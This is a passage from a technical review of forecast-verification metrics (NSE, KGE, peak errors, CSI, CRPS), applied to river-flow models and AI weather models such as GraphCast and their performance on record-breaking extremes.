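Some networks of that period did not match persistence. In *Short-term Hourly Streamflow Prediction with Graph Convolutional GRU Networks*, Sit, Demiray and Demir (2021) forecast the flow at one gauge in Iowa for the next 36 hours. They built several gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, which resemble LSTMs, and even the best had a lower NSE than persistence. A second kind of network, which also represented how the gauges connect along the river, did better than persistence only after the fifth hour. Both kinds of network received data on the rain that fell during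 those 36 hours, which a real forecaster would not have.

More recent results show that NSE depends strongly on the water being forecast. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses four learned models to forecast water levels up to 48 hours ahead. The table gives the median NSE over stations in 2019. The last column is approximate because it applies the formula above to these medians.

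| Region | NSE of persistence | NSE of best learned model | Best model against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissimmee lakes, Florida | 0.993 | 0.992 | −0.14 |
| Hendry–Collier canals, Florida | 0.941 | 0.938 | −0.05 |
| Miami-Dade canals, Florida | 0.755 | 0.811 | 0.23 |
| Louisiana marshes | 0.654 | 0.768 | 0.33 |
| Aire and Calder rivers, England | 0.523 | 0.626 | 0.22 |
| Houston bayous, Texas | −0.021 | 0.326 | 0.34 |

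The lakes have the highest NSE, but no learned model improved on persistence for them. The best model made its largest improvement over persistence on Houston's bayous, slow-moving creeks that rise quickly after rain, even though they have the lowest NSE.

The way an evaluator averages the errors matters too. Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *Hapi*, forecast river flow across the contiguous United States on a grid of cells about 5 km wide. They report three versions of the NSE for the same 24-hour forecasts:

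| Calculation | Persistence | Hapi |
|---|---|---|
| All grid cells and days pooled | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Median over individual grid cells | 0.823 | 0.902 |
| Median over 3,881 river gauges | 0.070 | 0.160 |

The largest rivers dominate the pooled score. If its baseline is one average for the whole country, a forecast can get most of the score just by predicting more water in the Mississippi than in a creek. The scores drop at the gauges for a different reason. The grid results compare forecasts with a reanalysis, a simulated reconstruction of past flows, and persistence repeats the previous day's reanalysis flow. Both forecasts therefore contain the reanalysis's errors when they are compared with gauge readings. Repeating the gauge's latest reading would probably score much better than 0.070.

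Persistence is not always a fair comparison. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) points out that its persistence baseline uses the previous day's flow, whereas its networks must estimate the flow from initial conditions and weather forecasts. A model that fails to beat such a baseline could still be useful on rivers without gauges.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is too flat

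Splitting the MSE into three parts distinguished the offset, flat and late sine-wave forecasts. The same split explains why high-scoring river models tend to miss peaks. Gupta and colleagues presented it in this form, and the derivation takes only a few steps.

The average of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. For the residuals, this gives

MSE = (mean residual)² + variance of the residuals.

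The second term is the variance of a difference, so it equals

s_f² + s_y² − 2r s_f s_y,

where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecast and the observations, and r is their correlation. Subtracting 2s_f s_y from the first two terms turns them into a square, and adding it back to the last term gives

MSE = (difference of means)² + (s_f − s_y)² + 2 s_f s_y (1 − r).

The middle term is zero when the forecast's swings are the right size. But the last term grows with s_f, so smaller swings reduce it. To find the best compromise, write the variance of the residuals another way:

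s_f² + s_y² − 2r s_f s_y = (s_f − r s_y)² + s_y² (1 − r²).

Only the first term on the right depends on s_f, and it is zero when s_f = r s_y. So for a given correlation r below 1, the forecast with the lowest MSE has swings only r times as large as the observed ones. Its NSE is r², the highest possible for that correlation.

The table shows this calculation for a correlation of 0.8 and a forecast with the correct mean. The last two columns assume a linear relationship between forecast and actual flow.

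| Forecast's swings relative to actual swings | NSE | Average forecast when the river is 100 units above its mean | Average river level when the forecast is 100 units above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 96 above | 67 above |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 80 above | 80 above |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 64 above | 100 above |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 48 above | 133 above |

The forecast with the highest NSE has swings that are 20% too small. A forecast with swings 40% too small scores the same as one with swings of the right size, so a developer who relies on NSE has no reason to prefer the one with the right swings.

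The last two columns show why a flat forecast can suit reservoir planning but fail at flood warning. When the best-scoring forecast is 100 units above the mean, the river is also 100 units above it on average, which is what a reservoir manager planning for average inflow needs. But when the river is 100 units above its mean, the same forecast averages only 64 units above. A warning service that issues an alert whenever the forecast crosses the flood level will therefore miss floods. Gupta and colleagues likewise note that the first relationship suits forecasts under normal conditions, while the second shows whether a model can forecast a flood when one occurs.

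Damping increases as the flow becomes less predictable. At a correlation of 0.98, the best-scoring forecast varies only 2% less than the river, but at 0.5 it varies half as much. The same effect makes weather models blur small storms more than large ones, because small storms are harder to predict.

### Fitting a model to 49 Austrian rivers

In practice, a model might not be able to change the size of its swings without changing its correlation. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fitted a simple rainfall–runoff model with six adjustable parameters to daily flows in 49 Austrian river basins, using five years of data for fitting and the next three for testing. They fitted the model to each basin twice, once to maximize NSE and once to maximize a new score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which weights the size of the swings separately.

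| Result in the fitting period | Fitted to NSE | Fitted to KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Basins with a standard deviation within 10% of the actual one | 18% | 100% |
| Basins with mean flow more than 10% off | 16% | 0% |

The correlations were almost the same under both methods, and fitting to KGE lowered the NSE only slightly. In the later test period, the models fitted to NSE still produced flows that varied too little. The models fitted to KGE had about the right variability in the median basin, though the results differed more between basins than before.

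In three basins, the second fit improved the correlation and brought the variability and mean closer to the observed values but lowered the NSE, so a developer who looked only at the NSE would have rejected the better fit. On the Glan River, the correlation rose from 0.888 to 0.889, the ratio of standard deviations went from 0.912 to 1.002 and the ratio of means from 1.028 to 1.007, but the NSE fell from 0.786 to 0.776.

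### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

The KGE combines the correlation with the ratios of standard deviations and means:

KGE = 1 − √[ (r − 1)² + (s_f/s_y − 1)² + (m/ȳ − 1)² ],

where m is the mean of the forecast. All three quantities are 1 for a perfect forecast, and so is the KGE. For the sine-wave forecasts from the start, it reverses the NSE's verdict:

| | 2 units too high | Swings 20% too small | One hour late |
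|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| KGE | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The flat forecast has the best NSE but the worst KGE. The KGE is less useful for detecting the other two faults. It measures the offset as a fraction of the mean, so adding 1,000 units to both the observations and the forecast would increase the first forecast's KGE from 0.98 to 0.998 without changing its residuals.

A persistence forecast is a late copy of the series, so its mean and standard deviation are almost exactly right. Its KGE is therefore almost equal to its correlation with the observations, and its NSE should be about 2 × KGE − 1. Zhang and colleagues reported median KGEs for persistence of 0.911, 0.779 and 0.669 at 24, 48 and 72 hours. The formula gives NSEs of 0.822, 0.558 and 0.338, close to the reported medians of 0.823, 0.560 and 0.339. At 24 hours, persistence had a higher median KGE than Hapi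 (0.911 against 0.891), although Hapi had the higher NSE.

*Mean squared error, deconstructed* (2021), a US Geological Survey paper, argues that composite scores in general are inherently subjective and are not interpretable even if their components are. For example, the sine-wave forecast with swings 20% too small has a KGE of 0.80, the same as a forecast with the right mean and swings but a correlation of 0.8. Their NSEs are 0.96 and 0.60, so the second has ten times the squared error relative to the variance of the series.

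The paper instead splits the MSE into parts that each represent one concept, such as season or variability, and combines the splits to represent more complex concepts, such as seasonal variability. It applies this method to three streamflow models at 1,021 US gauges. Gupta and colleagues would probably not object, since they introduced the KGE mainly to illustrate the problem with squared error, and they recommend reporting the correlation, mean and variability alongside any NSE.

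Fitting a model to the KGE also has a drawback. In *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) show that a linear model fitted this way has the same input weights as one fitted by ordinary least squares, all multiplied by a single factor so that the predictions vary as much as the training data. The mean of the predictions and their correlation with the training data stay the same. They also prove that no method of fitting can maximise both NSE and KGE.

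At a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the MSE rises by 11%. A forecaster could get the same result by stretching a least-squares forecast around its mean. The stretched forecast has higher peaks but no new information about which storms will cause floods, so it also exaggerates rises that turn out to be small. It is the forecast with swings of 1.0 in the table for a correlation of 0.8. When it is 100 units above the mean, the river averages only 80 units above it. Giving floods extra weight in training can have a similar drawback. In the Norfolk street-flood study, it led the model to predict shallow water over most of the map.

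### The height and timing of a peak

Someone who needs to know about peaks can measure them directly. For each flood, the evaluator finds the highest value in both series and calculates

peak-height error = 100 × ∣forecast peak − actual peak∣ / actual peak

peak-timing error = ∣time of forecast peak − time of actual peak∣.

Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* to test a hybrid model that builds equations for soil water and river flow into a trainable system. They compared it with other models, including the multi-timescale LSTM that Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Rainfall–Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network*. The table gives medians for relatively small US basins in 2009–2018. The last two rows cover floods so large that they occur less than once in 100 years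 on average.

| | Multi-timescale LSTM | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.726 | 0.710 |
| Peak-height error | 59.4% | about 39% |
| Peak-timing error | 5.5 hours | 3 hours |

The LSTM has the higher NSE but misses the height of the rarest floods by more than half. Gauch and colleagues trained it on squared error, scaled by each basin's variability, so some damping of the peaks is expected, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the error comes from that. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that the physical equations help the hybrid model handle conditions it has not seen before, and that an LSTM's internal values can reach a ceiling in extreme events. The two models also used different weather data.

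Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within the hybrid family by removing the part of the model that handles rain falling faster than the soil can absorb it. The median NSE fell only from 0.710 to 0.706, but the peak errors were larger for floods of every rarity. The missing process matters mostly during short, intense storms, which make up too few hours to affect the NSE much. Yang and colleagues conclude that aggregate scores don't reliably measure how well a model predicts peaks.

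Across 2,831 gauges, the hybrid model's median timing error was 4.5 to 6 hours, depending on how rare the flood was. The median error for the National Water Model, the US government's operational system, was 7 to 8 hours. The hybrid model also reproduced 33% more of the floods expected at most once in 50 years. A flood counted as reproduced if the predicted height was within 20% and the predicted time was within three hours. All these models received reconstructed past weather instead of weather forecasts, so real warnings would be less accurate.

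A daily time step can also hide missed peaks. For floods above 1 mm of runoff per hour, the median error in peak height for Yang and colleagues' hourly model was 36% to 42% lower than that of a daily version of the same model. A daily average spreads a two-hour surge over 24 hours, so an overlay plot of daily values could show a near-perfect match for a flood whose peak the model missed.

Peak errors can also hide faults in a forecast. The absolute timing error does not distinguish early from late forecasts, so a median of six hours could come from a constant delay or from a mix of early and late forecasts. Reporting the median signed error would separate the two. Both measures are calculated only for floods that happened, so they do not count false alarms.

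### Floods that persistence detects

Event-detection scores do count false alarms. The evaluator sets a flood threshold and sorts the results into hits, misses and false alarms. Two common scores are

critical success index (CSI) = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

Both ignore how far a forecast is above or below the threshold, so whether they reveal damping depends on which threshold is used. *AIFL* (2026), which describes a global streamflow model, reports results with single and dual thresholds. With a single threshold, forecasts and observations have to exceed the same flow. With a dual threshold, the observed flow has to exceed the river's own five-year flood level, for example, while the forecast has to exceed the five-year level in the model's simulations. If those levels are 1,000 and 800 cubic metres per second, a forecast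 of 850 counts as a flood only under the dual rule. With dual thresholds, at least 85% of AIFL's flood forecasts were correct for floods of up to the five-year level, and 100% were correct for rarer floods. Dual thresholds are a reasonable way to decide when to send a warning, since they correct for a model whose peaks are consistently too low. But the score then no longer shows this error, which matters to anyone using the forecast to map how far the water will spread.

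Persistence can do surprisingly well on these scores. Zheng and colleagues tested their four models on 150 storms in a simulated coastal drainage network, forecasting water depth up to six hours ahead. They counted a depth as an event if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the training data at that point in the network.

| | Persistence | Four learned models |
|---|---|---|
| NSE, future rain unknown | 0.267 | 0.305–0.479 |
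| CSI, future rain unknown | 0.302 | 0.250–0.274 |
| NSE, actual future rain supplied | 0.267 | 0.674–0.944 |
| CSI, actual future rain supplied | 0.302 | 0.361–0.625 |

When future rain was unknown, persistence had the worst NSE but the best event-detection score. Zheng and colleagues had trained the models with the actual future rain, then tested them with future rain set to zero. The models probably predicted that the water would drain away, while persistence kept the predicted level high. Even a rough rain forecast may change the result. On the real Miami-Dade canals in 2019, where the models received a statistical rain forecast, three of the four had a higher CSI than persistence.

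Zhang and colleagues found something similar for very rare floods. Hapi had the highest F1 in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven flood sizes and three horizons. The exception was the 100-year flood one day ahead, where persistence scored 0.470 and Hapi 0.468. Three days ahead, Hapi scored 0.208 and persistence 0.140. Hapi was also given reanalysis weather for the days it was forecasting, which is close to knowing the weather in advance.

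But persistence predicts a flood only when one is already under way, so it misses the first day of every flood. Its flood days are the actual flood days moved one day later. It therefore has almost as many false alarms as misses, and its F1 is the share of flood days that follow another flood day. A score of 0.470 means that 47% of the days above the 100-year level came straight after another such day. To measure how well a model warns of new floods, an evaluator can score only the forecasts made while the river was still below the threshold, and persistence would then have no hits.

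## Weather models that make storms too weak

Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which smooths weather maps for the same reason it flattens river forecasts. Uncertainty about a storm's position is enough to make the forecast storm weaker. Many of these models put storms in about the right place but make them too weak. In 2026 this tendency became part of a dispute over whether such models can forecast record-breaking weather.

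### The double penalty

Suppose the wind blows at 10 m/s everywhere except in one place, where a storm raises it to 30 m/s. A forecast that puts a full-strength storm in the wrong place is off by 20 m/s both where the storm is and where the forecast put it, so its squared errors add up to 800. A forecast with no storm is off by 20 m/s only where the storm is, so its total is 400. Meteorologists call the misplaced storm's two errors the double penalty.

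The table gives the expected total if the forecaster knows that the storm will hit one of several places, all equally likely.

| Forecast | Two possible places | Ten possible places |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one of them | 400 | 720 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 |
| Storm spread evenly over all of them | 200 | 360 |

The spread-out storm always does best, although it describes weather that cannot happen. With ten possible places, its strongest wind is only 12 m/s.

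The full-strength forecast has twice the squared error of the spread-out one in both columns. In general, an outcome picked at random from the correct range of possibilities has twice the expected squared error of their average, so its RMSE is 41% larger. A single run of a physics-based weather model resembles such a pick, especially several days ahead, which puts it at a disadvantage in any comparison by RMSE. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, warn that standard comparisons may lead people to mistake better smoothing for forecasting skill.

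Absolute error doesn't solve the problem. If the storm could hit any of ten places with equal probability, each has only a 10% chance of being hit, so the median wind is 10 m/s everywhere. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error therefore has no storm.

### Splitting the error by scale

Subich and colleagues at Canada's weather service tried to remove the smoothing from GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast forecasts the weather six hours ahead on a global grid with cells about 28 km wide, then uses that forecast as the input for the next six hours.

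They began by splitting each map into wave patterns of different sizes. A pattern with wavenumber k has k waves around the globe, so its wavelength is about 40,000/k km. At each scale, aₖ is the amplitude of the forecast's swings, bₖ is the amplitude of the actual swings, and the coherence cₖ is the correlation between the two maps. The squared error is then

MSE = Σₖ [ (aₖ − bₖ)² + 2 aₖ bₖ (1 − cₖ) ].

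This is the split used for rivers, applied to one scale at a time. The MSE is therefore lowest when aₖ = cₖbₖ. Small features lose the most amplitude because their coherence is usually lowest. During the training of a coarser version of GraphCast, the amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close to each other for features with a wavelength of about 400 km.

The damping comes from the factor aₖbₖ in the second term, so Subich and colleagues replaced it:

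new loss = Σₖ [ (aₖ − bₖ)² + 2 max(aₖ², bₖ²) (1 − cₖ) ].

Predicting a weaker storm no longer reduces the loss from a mismatch. The table shows both losses at one scale, with a coherence of 0.6 and an actual amplitude of 1.

| Forecast amplitude | MSE | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

MSE is lowest at an amplitude of 0.6, while the new loss is lowest at 1. The correction has to work scale by scale, because otherwise exaggerated large features could offset missing small ones. Raising the amplitude from 0.6 to 1 increases MSE by 25% at this scale if the coherence stays at 0.6.

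### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues took a published version of GraphCast and continued its training with the new loss on data from 2016 to 2021, starting with six-hour forecasts and working up to three days. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of this size from scratch. They tested the resulting model on data from 2022.

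In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of the actual energy (the squared amplitude) at a wavelength of about 1,250 km, which Subich and colleagues take as its effective resolution. They report 160 km for the retrained model, but using a different criterion. The retrained model was only slightly too smooth at medium scales, so the result of the original rule would have depended heavily on the exact cut-off. Its longer forecasts had too much energy at small scales, and 160 km is roughly where that excess begins. A version trained only on six-hour forecasts had a larger excess, which began at about 450 km, and its longer forecasts matched the actual weather less well at every scale.

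The improvement from 1,250 to 160 km is therefore in how realistic the detail looks, not in how accurately the model places it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a larger gain than any change of network design has achieved. In the paper's own comparison of ten AI weather models, every design trained on squared error lost energy at small scales, which supports the view that the loss function causes the smoothing.

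Tropical cyclones are a good test because their position depends on winds that extend over thousands of kilometres, while their strength depends on much smaller scales. Subich and colleagues compared both models with a database of observed cyclones, using forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022. The original GraphCast made the storms too weak, and the error grew the further ahead it forecast. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in the analysis, the weather centre's best estimate of current conditions, which itself makes storms somewhat too weak. The two models had equivalent position errors. Five days before Hurricane Ian, for example, both put the storm within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original model made it unrealistically weak.

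Retraining also made surface wind extremes more realistic at North American weather stations. It made little difference to the distribution of surface temperatures. The original model had hardly smoothed these, probably because they depend strongly on elevation and the model always receives an elevation map.

To check that extra training alone didn't explain the results, Subich and colleagues repeated the procedure with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. Both models remained too smooth, although absolute error restored some detail at wavelengths between 250 and 1,250 km.

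### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model that weakens storms may also miss record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time.

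The researchers counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any value in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather, for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

Over all hours of 2020, the AI models mostly had a lower RMSE than HRES. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every horizon. The AI models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, which Zhang calls "an implicit ceiling" in the University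 of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026), Sebastian Engelke, another of the researchers, says physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Three replies from October 2026, one with Zhang as an author, argue that much of this pattern would appear even if the AI models had no ceiling.

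### How an ideal forecast misses records

Consider a forecaster who always predicts the correct average of the possible temperatures. The actual temperature is then 2 °C lower, the same or 2 °C higher, with equal probability. Over 126 days, the forecast is 36 °C on 90 days, 38 °C on 30 days and 40 °C on 6 days. The previous record is 37 °C. If the outcomes split exactly as expected, the record days look like this:

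| Actual temperature | Margin over the record | Days | Average forecast | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 1 °C | 42 | 36.67 °C | 1.33 °C |
| 40 °C | 3 °C | 12 | 38.33 °C | 1.67 °C |
| 42 °C | 5 °C | 2 | 40 °C | 2 °C |

The forecast is too low on average for every group of records, and the mean residual grows linearly with the margin. Yet the forecaster has no ceiling and no bias over all 126 days. Selecting the hottest days also selects days when the unpredictable part of the temperature happened to be high. The forecaster also predicts too few records, with 36 days above 37 °C when there were actually 56.

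In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that, for any given information, a correct forecast of the mean is on average too low for outcomes above a threshold, and that this shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises. Real data mix many weather situations, so the line need not be as straight as in the table.

Scoring only the extreme days also rewards exaggeration. If the forecaster adds 2 °C to every forecast, the RMSE on record days falls from 1.77 to 1.20 °C, while the RMSE over all days rises from 1.63 to 2.58 °C. If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem.

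A better way to look for systematic error is to group the days by forecast instead of outcome. In the example, the actual temperature averages exactly 40 °C on the six days with a forecast of 40 °C. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends the same grouping for supermarket sales. Tichy points out that grouping by outcome always makes even a good forecast look wrong for products that sold nothing, because every forecast of average sales is above zero.

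Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and checked for it. In one check, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the record. In another, they shifted the forecasts towards more or less extreme values, which should compensate for some of the damping, and counted hits and false alarms at each setting. HRES did better in both. These checks are stronger evidence than the growing errors, but as the replies show, the results depend on which dataset is treated as the truth.

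ECMWF's physics-based forecasts provide more evidence that averaging matters. Besides HRES, the centre runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in more than 80% of heat-record cases and had a much lower RMSE on them. Neither forecast comes from a model trained on past weather, so a ceiling in training data can't explain the difference. But the ensemble ran at a lower resolution than HRES in 2022, so averaging may not be the only cause.

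### Counting the false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the false alarms that scoring only record days leaves out. They compared HRES with three AI models for 2022, scoring all four against the same analysis data. The table covers two of the AI models, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, and combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

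| Model and record type | Records missed | Predicted records that were false alarms | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES, heat | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast, heat | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora, heat | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| HRES, wind | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast, wind | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora, wind | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES predicted more of the records that occurred, but about two-thirds of the heat and wind records it forecast didn't happen. When Biegert and colleagues scored the forecasts only on records that occurred, HRES generally scored better, as in the earlier study.

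They also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which concentrates on extremes without ignoring false alarms. For a record t, an actual value y and a forecast f, the cost is

- (y − f)² if both are above the record
- (y − t)² if the forecast misses a record
- (f − t)² + 2(f − t)(t − y) if the forecast is a false alarm
- zero if both are below the record.

By this score HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer horizons. But the score penalises a false alarm more than a missed record. If the record is 40 °C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39 °C when the temperature reaches 41 °C, and 3 for forecasting 41 °C when it reaches 39 °C. This asymmetry keeps the mean as the best forecast, which favours models trained on squared error. It may not suit a warning service for which a missed heatwave is worse than a false alarm.

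Biegert and colleagues therefore also measured how much information each forecast contains, regardless of its amplitude. They used pairs of forecasts and outcomes to convert every forecast into probabilities. If the temperature usually reaches 40 °C when a model forecasts 38 °C, for example, the conversion corrects for that. After this conversion, the models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about records, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same approach on other versions of the models and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. Both studies fitted the conversion on the test data, so their results show the most information a forecaster could get from each model.

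### Scoring a range of outcomes

Comparing a forecast of the mean with a single physical run is awkward under any of these scores. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than z, the score is

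CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual value y is no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, this equals

(average distance from the members to the actual value) − ½ (average distance between two members).

The second average includes each member paired with itself, and some studies adjust it for ensemble size. Lower scores are better. With one member, the second average is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error.

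If an ensemble forecasts 37, 39, 41 and 43 °C for a day that reaches 41 °C, the average distance to the actual value is 2 and the average distance between members is 2.5. The CRPS is the first number minus half the second, or 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. Forecasting only the ensemble's mean of 40 °C would score 1.

The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral beyond a threshold. It can also be calculated by raising every value below the threshold to the threshold and then taking the ordinary CRPS. If the threshold is the record of 40 °C, the members become 40, 40, 41 and 43 °C, and on a day that reaches 41 °C the score is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. An ensemble entirely below 40 °C would score 1. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the first ensemble still scores 0.375, as a penalty for the chance it gave to a record, while the second scores zero. Because the average includes days with and without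 records, exaggerating the heat doesn't improve a model's average score.

Subich and colleagues used the CRPS to check whether their retrained model's extra detail was more than noise. They treated nine forecasts started 12 hours apart as an ensemble. Five days ahead, retraining with the new loss lowered the CRPS for the large-scale pressure pattern by 4.6% compared with the original model, but retraining with squared error lowered it by 2.6% and with absolute error by 4.4%. For winds about 1.5 km up, the new loss brought no improvement, and absolute error did best. The model's realistic storms are therefore stronger evidence for the new loss than these scores are.

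### AI ensembles against the physics-based ensemble

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one on land in 2022, with records from 1979–2021. The models were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of another Google model. The table shows how far they lowered the threshold-weighted CRPS, with ERA5 as the truth. In the middle row, the threshold is beyond the old record by two standard deviations of that month's yearly maximum.

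| Threshold | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat record | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Two standard deviations beyond the heat record | 55% to 62% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold record | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

For cold beyond the old record, the only negative result was U-Cast's forecast ten days ahead at the deepest threshold, which was 3.6% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

The AI ensembles did less well on wind. At the record threshold two days ahead, three of them were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the physics-based ensemble.

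A model can score well on record heat without predicting the actual records well. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the heat-record threshold came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but when records did occur, the model's ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble.

If training data capped the AI models' forecasts, all four ensembles should give too little probability to heat far beyond the old records. In forecasts made two days ahead of heat two standard deviations beyond the record, ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 predicted only about two-thirds as many cases as occurred, but U-Cast and GenCast-mini predicted more than twice as many as occurred. This is weak evidence against the claim by Garg and colleagues that all data-driven models must underestimate record-breaking extremes, because only 28 such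 cases occurred, many perhaps in the same heatwaves.

Wessel and colleagues looked only at heat, up to five days ahead, and used ECMWF's analysis as the truth. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so most of its misses came from errors that are easy to correct. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected physics-based ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

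### Two versions of the truth

These comparisons all measure forecasts against estimates of the weather. ERA5 and the analysis that starts each HRES forecast both combine observations with a weather model, and they often differ on which events are records. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2020, only a third of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the HRES analysis.

They repeated the comparison of HRES with deterministic AI models on a coarser grid. They kept the same forecasts and selected records and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors. The table shows the RMSE two days ahead, in °C for temperature and m/s for wind.

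| Records in ERA5 | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES analysis | GraphCast, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, the best model depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. This is common practice, but it means the models were scored against different targets. When the researchers also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, HRES still won, as expected from the table.

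HRES has the smaller error on wind records with either dataset. This is consistent with the double penalty, because strong winds often cover small areas. Retraining GraphCast also made its wind extremes more realistic but changed its temperatures little. But these errors are measured on records that occurred, so the selection effect applies here too. On wind records that both HRES and GraphCast had predicted, GraphCast had the lower RMSE against ERA5.

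The ensembles' results also depend on which dataset they are scored against. When scored against the HRES analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the heat-record threshold, though they mostly regained it further beyond the record. The two models that Wessel and colleagues tested had extra training on the HRES analysis, and their results against ERA5 were mixed.

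Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets use their readings. At 5,778 stations, the mean squared error of WeatherNext 2's probabilities for heat records was 10% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and 19% lower three and a half days ahead. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of WeatherNext 2's ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

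Wessel and colleagues show that these AI ensembles were no worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat in 2022. They say their results don't rule out a limit on what AI models can forecast beyond their training data.

### A mean or a plausible future

Damped swings are correct in a forecast of the mean, but they are an error if people read the forecast as a plausible future. For example, a storm might be equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing 30 m/s winds to one and leaving the other with 10 m/s. The correct mean forecast for each town is 20 m/s, but neither will have that wind speed.

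The difference matters whenever the consequences don't rise in proportion to the wind. Suppose damage grows with the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 20 m/s gives 8,000 units of damage, while the average damage from the two real possibilities, 30 m/s and 10 m/s, is (30³ + 10³)/2 = 14,000. Putting the mean forecast into a damage model therefore underestimates the expected damage by 43%, although the forecast is unbiased and has the lowest possible squared error.

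A sharper map avoids that mistake but can lead to another, because it shows one storm in one place with no sign that the storm could easily go elsewhere. With an ensemble of realistic forecasts, an analyst can calculate the damage for each member and then average the results. The analyst can still average the winds if someone needs the mean.

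## Foundation models tested on simple curves

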